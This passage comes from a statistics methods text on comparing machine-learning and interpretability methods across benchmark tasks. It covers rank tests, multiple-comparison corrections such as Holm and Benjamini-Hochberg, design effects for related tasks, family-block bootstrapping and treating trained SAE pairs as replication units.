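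SAE comparisons can include many near-copies of the same method. *SAEBench* (2025) trains each kind of SAE at three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and at many levels of sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the widths of their three SAEs made almost no difference to the probes. Entering all three as separate methods would give the SAE approach three places in every ranking and the rival baseline one. It is better to choose one version per method on validation data, or to average the versions' scores before ranking. Results for individual widths can go in a separate table.

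*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) ranks 19 activation-pooling strategies for concept probes. Of the 171 pairs, 77 differed significantly, with a critical difference of 8.07 ranks. Agarwal notes that many of these 77 pairs involve three clearly weak strategies. A parser fault also made one strategy an exact duplicate of ordinary mean pooling. Agarwal reports that the duplicate changes none of the significant pairs, but leaving it out would lower the critical difference to about 7.6.

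The pool also includes three strategies that average the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and several that average over the whole text. The common last-token strategy has a mean AUC of 0.764, only 0.016 below the leader, but its average rank is 13.1. Agarwal attributes the poor rank to losses on too many combinations of concept and model. This is right, but the last-token strategy also drops another place on a task for each of the similar averaging strategies that beats it.

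The p-value of 2.0 × 10⁻³⁶ in *PoolBench* also needs careful interpretation. With the paper's effective sample size of 12.1, the maximum Friedman statistic, n(k − 1), is 218, so even perfect agreement would give a chi-squared p-value of about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶. The published value must therefore come from the F version of the test or from a larger count, such as one that treats results on three language models as separate tasks.

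### Direct comparisons

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili recommend testing each pair of methods directly, with the Wilcoxon test if the differences are symmetric and the sign test otherwise. Adding another method then cannot change the p-value for methods A and B. The same is true of the paired t-test and the sign-flip test, which can be used for claims about mean scores.

It can still change whether that p-value counts as significant. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) show this in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, using time series classifiers on 108 datasets. They ran Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, which sets thresholds using the p-values of all pairs. For one group of four classifiers, they tried all 3,876 ways of adding four more from a list of 19. The additions produced four different patterns of significant pairs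 within the original group.

Average ranks were also unstable in a comparison that included the classifiers InceptionTime and DrCIF. When the researchers replaced a weaker relative of InceptionTime with a weaker relative of DrCIF, DrCIF moved ahead of InceptionTime, and the difference between them became significant.

Their alternative is a pairwise comparison matrix. Each cell gives the mean difference, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. The methods appear in order of mean score, so adding another method changes neither a cell nor the order of the existing methods. Part of their example looks like this, with mean accuracies in brackets:

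| Row minus column | ROCKET (0.8524) | H-InceptionTime (0.8516) | InceptionTime (0.8484) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET (0.8643) | +0.0119; 63/10/35; p = 0.0023 | +0.0127; 60/12/36; p = 0.0149 | +0.0160; 65/9/34; p = 0.0008 |
| ROCKET (0.8524) | | +0.0008; 51/8/49; p = 0.7452 | +0.0041; 58/7/43; p = 0.1549 |
| H-InceptionTime (0.8516) | | | +0.0033; 51/21/36; p = 0.0489 |

The matrix has two main weaknesses. It relies on means, so a few tasks with very large differences can determine the order, and it doesn't control false positives across the table. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues treat the p-values as descriptions of this benchmark only, since researchers often choose methods because they already do well on it. This is reasonable, but their software bolds cells with p-values below 0.05 by default, which encourages readers to treat them as ordinary significance tests. The value of 0.0489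 in the last row is weak evidence in a table of ten comparisons.

### Cycles among pairwise winners

Direct comparisons between pairs of methods may not produce a ranking. Suppose three methods run on 60 constructed tasks. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on 20 tasks, B, C, A on another 20, and C, A, B on the rest. A beats B on 40 tasks, B beats C on 40, and C beats A on 40. Each result has a sign-test p-value of 0.013, but every method loses to another. The average ranks are all 2.0, so the Friedman test detects no difference.

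Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles when they compared language models by accuracy, speed and length of output. On a logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They searched over sets of models and measures and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. Average ranks avoided the cycles, but in 44 of the 57 subjects they could reverse the order of two models by adding another one.

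These cycles come from combining different measures, and they may be much less common when every task uses AUC. Across the paper's main comparisons, which include sets of similar accuracy measures, about 94% of pairwise results formed a consistent order. When no such order exists, the paper recommends checking whether one method still beats all the others. If none does, researchers can report the smallest group whose members all beat every method outside it. Bradley-Terry models always produce an order because they give each method a single strength, which assumes that there are no true cycles.

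Means also always produce an order, and adding a method never changes the order of the others. But in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) found that means are easier to manipulate than mean win rates, which order models the same way as average ranks when there are no ties. They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first, assuming a perfect score on each. On a suite of 24 tasks, the median was 13 under mean scores and 22 under mean win rates. Average ranks are therefore useful for a public leaderboard with a fixed set of entrants. But the maintainers of HELM, a large benchmark for language models, switched one leaderboard from win rates to mean scores in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with.

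### Ranks and raw scores in one study

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They tested models simple enough for people to inspect directly, using nine regression methods on 137 datasets and seven classification methods on 79. They ran Friedman and Nemenyi tests on the ranks, and Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction on the raw scores.

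For regression, the two approaches gave different results:

| Comparison | Average ranks | Raw scores (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) and symbolic regression | EBM alone in the top group | No significant difference |
| Linear regression and LASSO, a version that drops weak inputs | Same bottom group | No significant difference |
| All other pairs | Three broad groups | Almost all significant |

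(An EBM adds up a learned curve for each input, and symbolic regression searches for a short formula. R² is the share of variation that a model explains.)

Billa and colleagues explain the disagreement about EBM by noting that a method can rank consistently higher but win by very small margins. That is plausible, but the set of methods compared may also contribute. The study includes another method closely related to EBM, and including closely related methods can widen a gap in average rank. The best check is the share of datasets on which EBM beats symbolic regression, which the researchers also calculated. The Wilcoxon result may also be unreliable, because R² has no lower limit and a few extremely poor fits can heavily skew the differences.

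The researchers also conclude that LASSO is no less accurate than ordinary linear regression, but a non-significant difference does not establish this, even with 137 datasets.

For classification, the two approaches largely agreed. EBM did best and naive Bayes worst, but neither approach gave a clear order among the other five methods.

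## Correcting for many tests

Testing pairs of methods directly avoids the problems of average ranks, but it produces many p-values, and some will be small by chance. Comparing every pair among 27 methods takes 27 × 26/2 = 351 tests. Interpretability papers often repeat the same comparison at several layers, SAE widths and training-set sizes, and with more than one metric. Six methods form 15 pairs, so comparing them at three layers, three widths and five training-set sizes, with two metrics, takes 15 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 1,350 tests. If no method differed from any other, about 68 of these tests would still give p-values below 0.05.

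Comparing methods A and B separately on each task adds more chances for a false positive. If A and B are equally good on all 113 tasks in a collection, testing each task at the 5% level gives 113 × 0.05 = 5.65 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.7%.

The right correction depends on the question:

| Question | Tests | Correction |
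|---|---|---|
| Does any method differ from the others? | One overall test, such as Friedman's | None |
| Which pairs differ? | One per pair | Holm |
| On which tasks does A beat B? | One per task | Holm to name the tasks, replicability analysis to count them |

Many papers compare pairs of methods only after a significant Friedman test. Holm's procedure limits false positives without that first step, so requiring a significant Friedman test can only make researchers miss differences.

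### Bonferroni and Holm

The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a declared group of tests. Bonferroni's correction keeps it below a chosen level α by comparing each of m p-values with α/m. For 351 pairs and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.00014.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
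2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on up to α.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Everything before it is significant.

If three tests give p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.045, the Bonferroni threshold for each is 0.0167, so only 0.012 passes. Holm's thresholds, from the smallest p-value to the largest, are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass.

The looser thresholds still keep the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis to at most α. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the smallest p-value among them, it has tested at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most α.

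Papers can report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's method multiplies the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, by m, m − 1 and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. In the example, the adjusted values are 0.036, 0.040 and 0.045.

### Procedures that use the logic of pairs

García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, describe two procedures that find more differences than Holm's. Both use the fact that the null hypotheses for pairs of methods are logically related. If methods A and B differ, a third method C cannot equal both, so at most one of the three null hypotheses can still be true. Shaffer's procedure divides α by the largest number of null hypotheses that could still be true. After one difference is established among five methods,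 Shaffer's procedure divides α by six, while Holm's divides it by nine.

The Bergmann-Hommel procedure lists every logically possible combination of true null hypotheses. Two methods count as different only if every combination that includes their null hypothesis has at least one p-value no larger than α divided by the number of hypotheses in that combination.

García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 datasets. Of the ten pairs, four differed significantly under the Nemenyi test, five under Holm, six under Shaffer and eight under Bergmann-Hommel. The sixth-smallest p-value, 0.0101, was just above Holm's threshold of 0.0100 but below Shaffer's 0.0125.

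García and Herrera (2008) advise against the Nemenyi test and strongly encourage Shaffer's procedure. They recommend Bergmann-Hommel only when the differences between methods are small, because it takes so much computation. It has to consider every combination of null hypotheses that could all be true together, and there are 51 of these for five methods, 21,146 for nine, and more than 10²⁰ for 27.

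Shaffer's procedure assumes that if two of the three null hypotheses comparing methods A, B and C are true, the third is too. This holds for claims about means, but it can fail for sign tests. Suppose the order from best to worst is B, A, C on half the tasks and A, C, B on the other half. A and B are even, and so are B and C, but A always beats C. Two null hypotheses are true and one is false, so the procedure's guarantee no longer applies. Skewed differences can cause the same problem for the Wilcoxon test. Holm's procedure doesn't make this assumption and is the safer default for both tests.

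### The false discovery rate

With hundreds of tests, guarding against even one false positive may be too strict. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If R results are significant and V of them are false positives, the false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, counted as zero when R is zero. When every null hypothesis is true, it equals the familywise error rate.

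The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which the p-value is at most iα/m, where m is the number of tests and α is the target false discovery rate. It declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Unlike Holm's procedure, it can declare a result significant even if its p-value is above its own threshold, as long as a larger p-value meets its threshold.

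Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. In one group of 15 comparisons, the difference in mortality had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. This is above Holm's threshold of 0.05/12 = 0.0042 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, so the difference is significant only under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the familywise error rate when a single error could make the whole conclusion wrong, such as when doctors choose one new treatment from several. Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, such as listing tasks on which to study SAE probes further.

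Easy wins can distort the results of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Suppose a paper reports ten comparisons, eight of them against a baseline that barely beats guessing, with p-values near zero. The other two p-values are 0.04 and 0.60. The ninth threshold is 0.045, so the result with p = 0.04 counts as a discovery. Without the eight easy wins, its threshold would be 0.025 and it would fail. Holm's threshold for this result is 0.025 in both cases.

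### Which procedures allow correlated tests

Tests that share methods or tasks are usually correlated. The procedures differ in how much of this they tolerate:

| Procedure | Limits | Valid for correlated tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm | Familywise error rate | Yes, always |
| Shaffer, Bergmann-Hommel | Familywise error rate | Yes, if the logic of pairs holds |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | Proved for independence and a form of positive dependence |
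| Benjamini-Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Yes, always |

Dey and Bhandari (2025), in *Some Results on Generalized Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures under Dependence*, note that positive dependence is common when many treatments are compared with a single control. For example, if the baseline scores low by chance, every method compared with it looks better. Comparing all pairs is different, because a high score for B makes A look worse in one comparison and B look better against C in another.

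*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate under positive dependence, but left all-pairs comparisons open. Simulations suggested that the procedure works for those comparisons too. The paper also gives a correction that is valid under any dependence, which divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 351 tests this sum is 6.44, so a level of 0.05 becomes 0.0078.

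A procedure can limit the average error and still allow many errors in the same study. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives the extreme case, in which all the tests are the same test. Applied to 113 copies of one task with no true difference, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would produce no discoveries in 95% of studies and 113 false discoveries in the other 5%.

All these procedures also assume that each p-value is valid on its own. If a Wilcoxon test treats closely related tasks as independent, its p-value may be far too small, and Holm's correction won't fix that.

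### How many tasks does A really win?

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, also object to counting the tasks on which a win is significant when each task is tested separately. They replace the count with a lower bound, k, which lets a researcher say with 95% confidence that A is truly better than B on at least k of the N tasks.

To find the bound, sort the p-values as p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍N₎. For each u, test the null hypothesis that A is better on fewer than u tasks. The Bonferroni version uses

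p(at least u) = (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

Start with u = 1 and stop when the result exceeds 0.05. The last u that passes is the bound.

One of their examples compares two programs that learn to classify product reviews in one category and then classify reviews in another. Four categories give 12 combinations, and each test set appears in three of them. Ten of the 12 p-values are below 0.05. The sixth-smallest is 0.0038, and 7 × 0.0038 = 0.027, which is below 0.05. The seventh is 0.0119, and 6 × 0.0119 = 0.071, which is above 0.05, so the bound is six. Holm's procedure identifies the six combinations with the smallest p-values.

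For independent tasks, Dror and colleagues recommend a version based on Fisher's method of combining p-values:

p(at least u) = P(χ² ≥ −2 × [ln p₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln p₍N₎])

where χ² has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. They use it to compare two grammar parsers on seven genres of text. Only two p-values are below 0.05, and the Bonferroni bound is one, but Fisher's bound is five. If the better parser truly won on fewer than five genres, at least three null hypotheses would be true. But even the three largest p-values (0.097, 0.098 and 0.166) combine to 0.045, which is too small for that to be plausible. This version can't name the five genres.

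Fisher's version is also unreliable when tasks are related. In a simulation with 100 true null hypotheses, many of them correlated, it produced at least one false win in 23% of runs, compared with 5% for Bonferroni's.

The p-values must also depend on which method did better. In another example, Dror and colleagues compare two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages. They list six languages where one program, MIMICK, does better, but its accuracy is lower in three of them: Tamil, Basque and Indonesian. Fisher's bound is 16 languages, although MIMICK scores higher in only 13. The analysis apparently used two-sided p-values, which are small when there is a large difference in either direction. With one-sided p-values, Holm's procedure would select only Hungarian, Chinese and Czech.

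The constructed table shows how cautious the bound can be. With within-task noise of 0.006, as before, only two wins are significant on their own, both for B. The smaller win has a p-value of 0.023, far above Holm's threshold of 0.025/11 = 0.0023 when each direction gets half of the 5%. Only the larger win remains significant, so B is truly better on at least one task, while the bound for A is zero despite its nine wins.

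These bounds concern only the tasks tested, and Dror and colleagues consider them most useful when the tasks differ from each other. (Hierarchical models offer another answer to multiplicity, by shrinking extreme results towards the average.)

### 351 tests on 142 datasets

*Beyond IID (2026)* compares 11 models for predicting outcomes, such as whether a transaction is fraudulent, from tables of data. Eight of the models appear in three versions (with default settings, tuned, and tuned with several configurations combined) and the other three in one, for a total of 27 methods. On each of 142 datasets, the researchers rescaled the errors so that the best method scored 0 and the worst 1.

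A Friedman test gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁷³. The researchers then ran a Wilcoxon test on each of the 351 pairs and applied Holm's correction. They found significant differences for 260 pairs, or 74.1% (the paper prints 74.6%).

This is a sound way to test which pairs differ, but the 74% should be interpreted cautiously. Twenty-four of the 351 pairs are versions of the same model. Two of the models had no results on the 22 largest datasets, so the researchers substituted scores from a default random forest, a standard tree-based method. Holm's correction accounts for the number of tests but not for these substitutions.

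The researchers repeated the 351 tests within each of 11 overlapping subsets of the datasets and corrected each subset's results separately. The share of significant pairs ranged from 75.5% on 103 datasets with random train-test splits to 5.1% on 18 datasets whose test examples came from new groups, such as unseen hospitals. The smaller number of datasets may explain much of that gap. With fewer than 14 datasets, no pair could be significant under an exact Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction, because the smallest possible p-value, 2/2ⁿ for n datasets, would exceed Holm's first threshold of 0.00014 (0.05/351).

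The paper also claims that models pretrained on many tables significantly outperform the others on half of the individual datasets, but it describes no correction across the 142 datasets for this claim. Where a dataset had three or fewer splits, a model counted as significantly better if it won all of them. With three independent splits, one or the other of two equally good models would win all three a quarter of the time.

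### 57 tests in four groups

In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026) used probes to study networks that predict how well variants of a protein work. The effect of one mutation can depend on others, and the researchers wanted to know where in a network these interactions become readable. They trained four network designs at three depths, with the same 20 random seeds each time.

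They divided 57 tests into four groups and applied Holm's correction within each:

| Group | Tests | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network's predictions | 11 | 3 |
| How well predictions reproduce three- and four-way interactions | 22 | 2 |
| How well probes recover those interactions from the final layer | 22 | 4 |
| How well probes recover two-way interactions from the first stage | 2 | 2 |

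Each test was an exact sign-flip test over all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sign patterns of the 20 paired differences. Two adjusted p-values in the second group are 22 × 2/2²⁰ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, the lowest value possible there, so the deeper network must have done better with every seed in both comparisons.

The two significant results in the last group are less informative than they look. Each compares a design that mixes information from pairs of positions with a design that cannot represent pairs at that stage. The two comparison designs have the same probe score, so the tests essentially repeat one result, which is unsurprising given the network's structure.

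The plan is a good example, with two limitations. The researchers added 40 tests to the original 17 and froze the plan before seeing any results on depth, but they may already have seen the results of the original 17. The 20 seeds also measure only training noise on a single protein dataset.

### Where to draw the boundary of a group

How tests are grouped for correction can change the conclusion. In the protein study, one design predicted better with four layers than with two. The p-value was about 0.0016 before correction and 0.0148 after correction within its group of 11 tests. If all 57 tests had formed one group, the adjusted value would have been at least 0.077, and the result would not have been significant.

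Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a public dispute of this kind over a study of low-level lead exposure in children, which measured 35 outcomes, divided into three groups. A familywise correction within each group leaves six significant outcomes, but a correction across all 35 leaves two. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure leaves nine whether it is applied within each group or across all 35.

A good rule is to put two tests in the same group if either result could support the same claim. If a paper claims that SAE probes win "at some layer", the tests at every layer belong together. If it makes separate claims about accuracy and training cost for different readers, separate groups are reasonable, but the abstract shouldn't then mention only the claim that succeeded.

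A claim that method A beats method B at every layer needs no correction, because each layer must pass at the 0.05 level and adding layers makes the claim harder to establish. Choosing one layer and width on validation data, as for rankings, also avoids the need for correction because it leaves only one test.

### Choices nobody recorded

Every correction requires knowing which tests belong to the group being corrected. Benjamini and Hochberg state that the hypotheses are "assumed to be known in advance". Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of layer and SAE width and reports only the best, with p = 0.01. A Bonferroni correction would raise this to 0.20, but readers who see only one test have no reason to apply it. If the 20 tests were independent and no combination made a difference, the smallest p-value would be 0.01 or less 18% of the time.

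Sometimes even the researcher cannot say how many tests to correct for. A researcher who drops a noisy dataset after seeing the scores, and would have changed the metric if that had not helped, has run only one or two tests. But the correction formula needs the number of tests they might have run, which has no definite value.

Publishing a dated plan before the results prevents much of this. The protein study archived its plan with checksums, which reveal later changes to a file but do not prove when it was written. After exploration, the best remedy is to choose one comparison and run it once on tasks that were not used to choose it.

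## Datasets that are related, and how many are enough

The tests and corrections in the previous sections treat each task as independent evidence, so they count a probe's wins on 80 of 113 tasks as 80 independent successes. But many of the 113 tasks share texts, labels or subject matter, and a method that does well on one task will often do well on similar ones.

### Families in the list of 113 tasks

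Kantamneni and colleagues list every task with its source. Grouping the tasks by source and by the kind of text they use gives 41 families:

| Family | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase, such as "blood pressure" | 21 |
| Facts about people in Wikidata, such as their occupation | 9 |
| Headlines, such as whether they are about Iran | 5 |
| Moral judgements | 5 |
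| Common sense about time | 4 |
| Sixteen families of three tasks each | 48 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 2 |
| Nineteen tasks that are alone in their family | 19 |

In most of the families of three, the tasks use three labels from one dataset, one label per task. For example, one dataset contains pairs of sentences, and its three tasks are to detect whether the second sentence follows from the first, whether it contradicts the first, and whether it does neither. Another family's tasks are to detect worry, happiness and sadness in tweets.

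Tasks like these can depend on each other in several ways. Most obviously, they can share examples. If three tasks draw on the same pool of tweets, an unusual batch affects all three scores.

Two datasets may also have complementary labels. With two labels, "is it X?" and "is it not X?" have the same AUC, because reversing both the labels and the scores leaves it unchanged. A table with both tasks would count one result twice. With three labels, the tasks overlap only partially, but a probe that confuses neutral sentence pairs with contradictory ones will still lose points on both the "is it neutral?" and "is it contradictory?" tasks.

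Tasks from one source can be related even if they share no examples, because the texts have similar lengths, styles and labelling errors. The 21 phrase tasks also require the same skill, noticing that two particular words occurred.

Finally, tasks from different sources may share a concept. Two separate news collections each supply three tasks about topics. One task is to classify whether a historical figure was a politician, and another is to do the same for people in Wikidata. All of California lies in the time zone labelled "Los Angeles" in one task, so a probe that recognises Californian places can also identify some of the places in that time zone. The 41 families don't capture these links, so the families are not fully independent.

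When comparing methods A and B, only the correlation between paired differences (A's score minus B's on each task) matters. Two tasks are related if A's lead on one helps predict its lead on the other. Equally hard tasks can be unrelated, because subtracting B's score from A's removes much of the effect of difficulty. More test examples reduce the part of the correlation that comes from shared noise, but not the part that comes from a shared source or concept, which affects the true differences.

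### The design effect

We can calculate how much information related tasks carry by assuming that every family has m tasks, every paired difference has variance σ², and any two differences from the same family have correlation ρ. We also assume that differences from separate families are independent.

1. The m differences in a family have a sum with variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The second term appears because each task has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others.
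2. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the family's mean, σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m.
3. With F families there are n = Fm tasks, and the overall mean has variance σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/n.

If the tasks were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The extra factor is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of tasks is n divided by the design effect. The same formula is standard in medicine. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) uses it for trials that assign whole groups of patients, such as everyone at one general practice, to a treatment. Patients at the same practice tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information than a patient from a practice not yet in the trial.

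If the 113 tasks formed 60 equal families, each would have 1.88 tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same family, the design effect would be 1 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 1.44, and the 113 tasks would count as about 78 independent ones. The standard error would be 20% larger than the usual formula gives.

Adding tasks to existing families quickly stops helping. As m grows, the effective number of tasks approaches F/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.5, the 21 phrase tasks carry as much information as 1.9 independent tasks, and adding a thousand more phrases would raise that only to about 2.

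### Unequal families

Real families differ in size, and this makes the loss worse. For a plain mean over tasks, Rutterford and colleagues give a formula that simplifies to

design effect = 1 + (Σm_i²/n − 1)ρ

where m_i is the number of tasks in family i. Large families count heavily in this sum because their sizes are squared. Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the average size instead makes a planned study too small. They recommend allowing for unequal sizes when the standard deviation of the sizes is more than 23% of their mean. For the 41 families above, it is 119%.

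The effective number of tasks therefore depends on both the correlation and the grouping:

| Grouping of the 113 tasks | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 equal families | 96 | 78 | 63 |
| 61 families: as listed above, but with each phrase as its own family | 81 | 57 | 41 |
| 41 families: as listed above | 53 | 29 | 18 |

The last two rows differ only in how they treat the phrases. Either choice is defensible, since the phrases come from unrelated fields but require the same skill. At a correlation of 0.5, the choice changes the effective number of tasks from 57 to 29. Researchers should therefore choose the grouping before they see the scores and report how the interval changes under a coarser grouping.

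Giving less weight to tasks in large families recovers some of the lost precision. With a correlation of 0.5, the weights that minimise the variance raise the effective number for the 41 families from 29 to 53. But they also change the quantity being estimated, which is no longer the simple mean over the 113 tasks.

Researchers can estimate ρ from the score table by comparing the variation between families with the variation within them. In the constructed table, differences within a family are at most 0.002 apart, while the family means range from −0.030 to +0.009. This gives an estimated ρ of 0.99 and a design effect of 2.3, so the 12 tasks count as about five. The estimate is very uncertain when there are few families, and Rutterford and colleagues suggest checking how the required sample size changes over a range of plausible values of ρ.

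### The constructed table by family

The simplest way to account for related tasks is to average the differences within each family. In the constructed table, the mean differences in thousandths of AUC are +7 for news, +4 for occupations, +1.5 for emotions, −30 for grammar, −11 for entailment and +9 for code. A paired t-test then treats these six means as independent observations.

Their mean is −0.0033, with a standard deviation of 0.0149 and a standard error of 0.0149/√6 = 0.0061. With five degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.571 standard errors, or −0.019 to +0.012. Treating the 12 tasks as independent gave an interval of −0.0078 to +0.0066, less than half as wide. A's record also looks weaker by family, since it won 9 of 12 tasks but leads in only four of six families.

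The standard error in this calculation now allows for related tasks, but weighting families equally has also changed the target from the mean over tasks (−0.0006) to the mean over families. The mean over families is the better target if the number of tasks in each family is an accident of how someone collected them, while the mean over tasks is better if the mix of tasks reflects what users will do.

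A cluster-robust standard error keeps the original target. For each family, subtract the overall mean from every difference and add up the results to get r_i. Then

SE = √[(F/(F − 1)) × (r_1² + … + r_F²)] / n

For the constructed table, this gives a standard error of 0.0042, compared with 0.0033 when we ignore the families. With five degrees of freedom, the interval around −0.0006 is −0.011 to +0.010. So related tasks account for part of the extra width, and the change of weights accounts for the rest.

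Even this standard error is rough. Combining the design effect of 2.3 with the estimated variance of a single difference gives a standard error of 0.0053 for the same mean. Both methods are reasonable, but six families are too few to show which is more accurate.

### Resampling whole families

The family-block bootstrap avoids a formula for the standard error and works for almost any summary, including medians and win rates:

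1. Assign each task to a family and average any repeated seeds within each task.
2. Draw F families at random with replacement. Keep all the tasks in each drawn family, and include a family twice if it comes up twice.
3. Compute the summary from the drawn families, using the weights that match the claim.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

According to the paper on *ClusterBootstrap*, an R package for this kind of analysis, resampling should reflect how the data were collected. If researchers chose 60 datasets and made several tasks from each, they should resample the datasets. Resampling individual tasks would treat tasks from the same dataset as if they had been chosen independently.

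This bootstrap's intervals are too narrow when there are few families. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, simulated trials with 6, 12 or 24 clusters in each arm and very skewed costs. In 20,000 simulations per setting, they counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference. Average coverage ranged from 86.4% to 93.8% for two versions of the bootstrap, and from 93.5% to 94.8% for intervals based on a cluster-robust standard error. The version that keeps clusters intact, as in the steps above, always did worst.

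Flynn and Peters conclude that a trial probably needs at least 24 clusters per arm before the bootstrap is worth considering over the robust method. A score table has one set of families instead of two arms, so this number is only a rough guide.

In the constructed table, bootstrapping over all 46,656 ways to draw six families gives a 95% interval for the average family of −0.015 to +0.006, about a third narrower than the t interval of −0.019 to +0.012. The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. The bootstrap treats the six observed families as the whole population, which makes the variance 5/6 of what it should be, and the percentiles don't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few families.

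The sign-flip test can also work with families of related tasks. Researchers average the paired differences within each family, then flip signs by family, so that all the tasks in a family change sign together. The rest of the test stays the same.

Flipping the signs of a whole family together preserves the correlation within it, which flipping tasks one at a time would destroy. The six families in the constructed table have 64 sign patterns, and 48 of them give a mean at least as extreme as −0.0033, so p = 0.75. A test of the average task instead flips the sign of each family's total and divides the sum by 12, which gives p = 60/64, or 0.94.

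This test has low sensitivity when there are few families, because its smallest possible p-value now depends on the number of families. With six families, that minimum is 2/64, or 0.031. With five, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level, even if each family has 20 tasks.

### A comparison across 60 families

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) applied the family-block bootstrap to the 113 tasks. The paper proposes training SAEs with an extra penalty when linear probes fitted to the reconstruction would make different predictions from those fitted to the original activations.

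On GPT-2 small, the new training reduced this disagreement by about 11% without worsening reconstruction. It might therefore also concentrate each concept into a few SAE features, which would help probes that use only those features. To test this, Deshpande trained two SAEs on the same layer of another language model, Pythia-160M, one with the penalty and one without. Their reconstruction error and sparsity were nearly equal.

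Deshpande trained probes on five features from each SAE for all 113 tasks, with ten random seeds. The new SAE's mean AUC was 0.00387 lower after averaging over seeds within each task, then over tasks within each of 60 families, and then over families. Resampling the families 10,000 times gave a 95% interval for the difference of −0.00691 to −0.00115.

This analysis handles related tasks well, and 60 families are enough for a reasonable bootstrap. The interval excludes zero, so the new SAE's lower mean is unlikely to be due to which families happen to be in the suite. However, the new SAE scored higher in 29 of the 60 families, so its losses must have been larger on average than its gains. These results don't support a claim that it usually does worse.

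The new SAE also had the lower mean with all ten probe seeds, by 0.0009 to 0.0066, so randomness in fitting the probes doesn't explain the result. But the ten seeds aren't independent confirmations, because they all used the same two SAEs and the same tasks.

### One trained pair is one replication

Deshpande warns that "the trained checkpoint pair is the replication unit", so the result applies only to these two SAEs, however many tasks and probe seeds the comparison includes. One unlucky training run could have lowered the scores in all 60 families, and resampling families would not reveal it.

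The result is therefore good evidence against using this particular SAE for sparse probes, but only weak evidence that the training method is worse. Deshpande had planned to train more pairs only if the first result was favourable, which saved computing time but left open whether the method itself is worse.

Deshpande's work on GPT-2 shows how much replication can matter. It compared three pairs of SAEs that used different starting weights. One test replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how often the model still completed a sentence with the right name. The new SAE in each pair was less accurate than the other, by 2.39, 0.88 and 1.51 percentage points. For each pair, a 95% interval for the difference, from resampling 2,048 prompts, lay entirely below zero.

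But if we treat the three pairs as the observations, the mean is −1.59 points and the 95% interval is −3.5 to +0.3. The interval is wide because the size of the loss varies between pairs, and because with only three observations the interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean. All three pairs show a loss, so the method probably harms this ability, but the evidence is weaker than three significant results would suggest.

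Three pairs can also be enough. Disagreement between linear probes fell by 10.61%, 11.38% and 10.84%, and the same calculation gives an interval of 10.0% to 11.9%. The effect is much larger than the variation between training runs, so further runs would add little.

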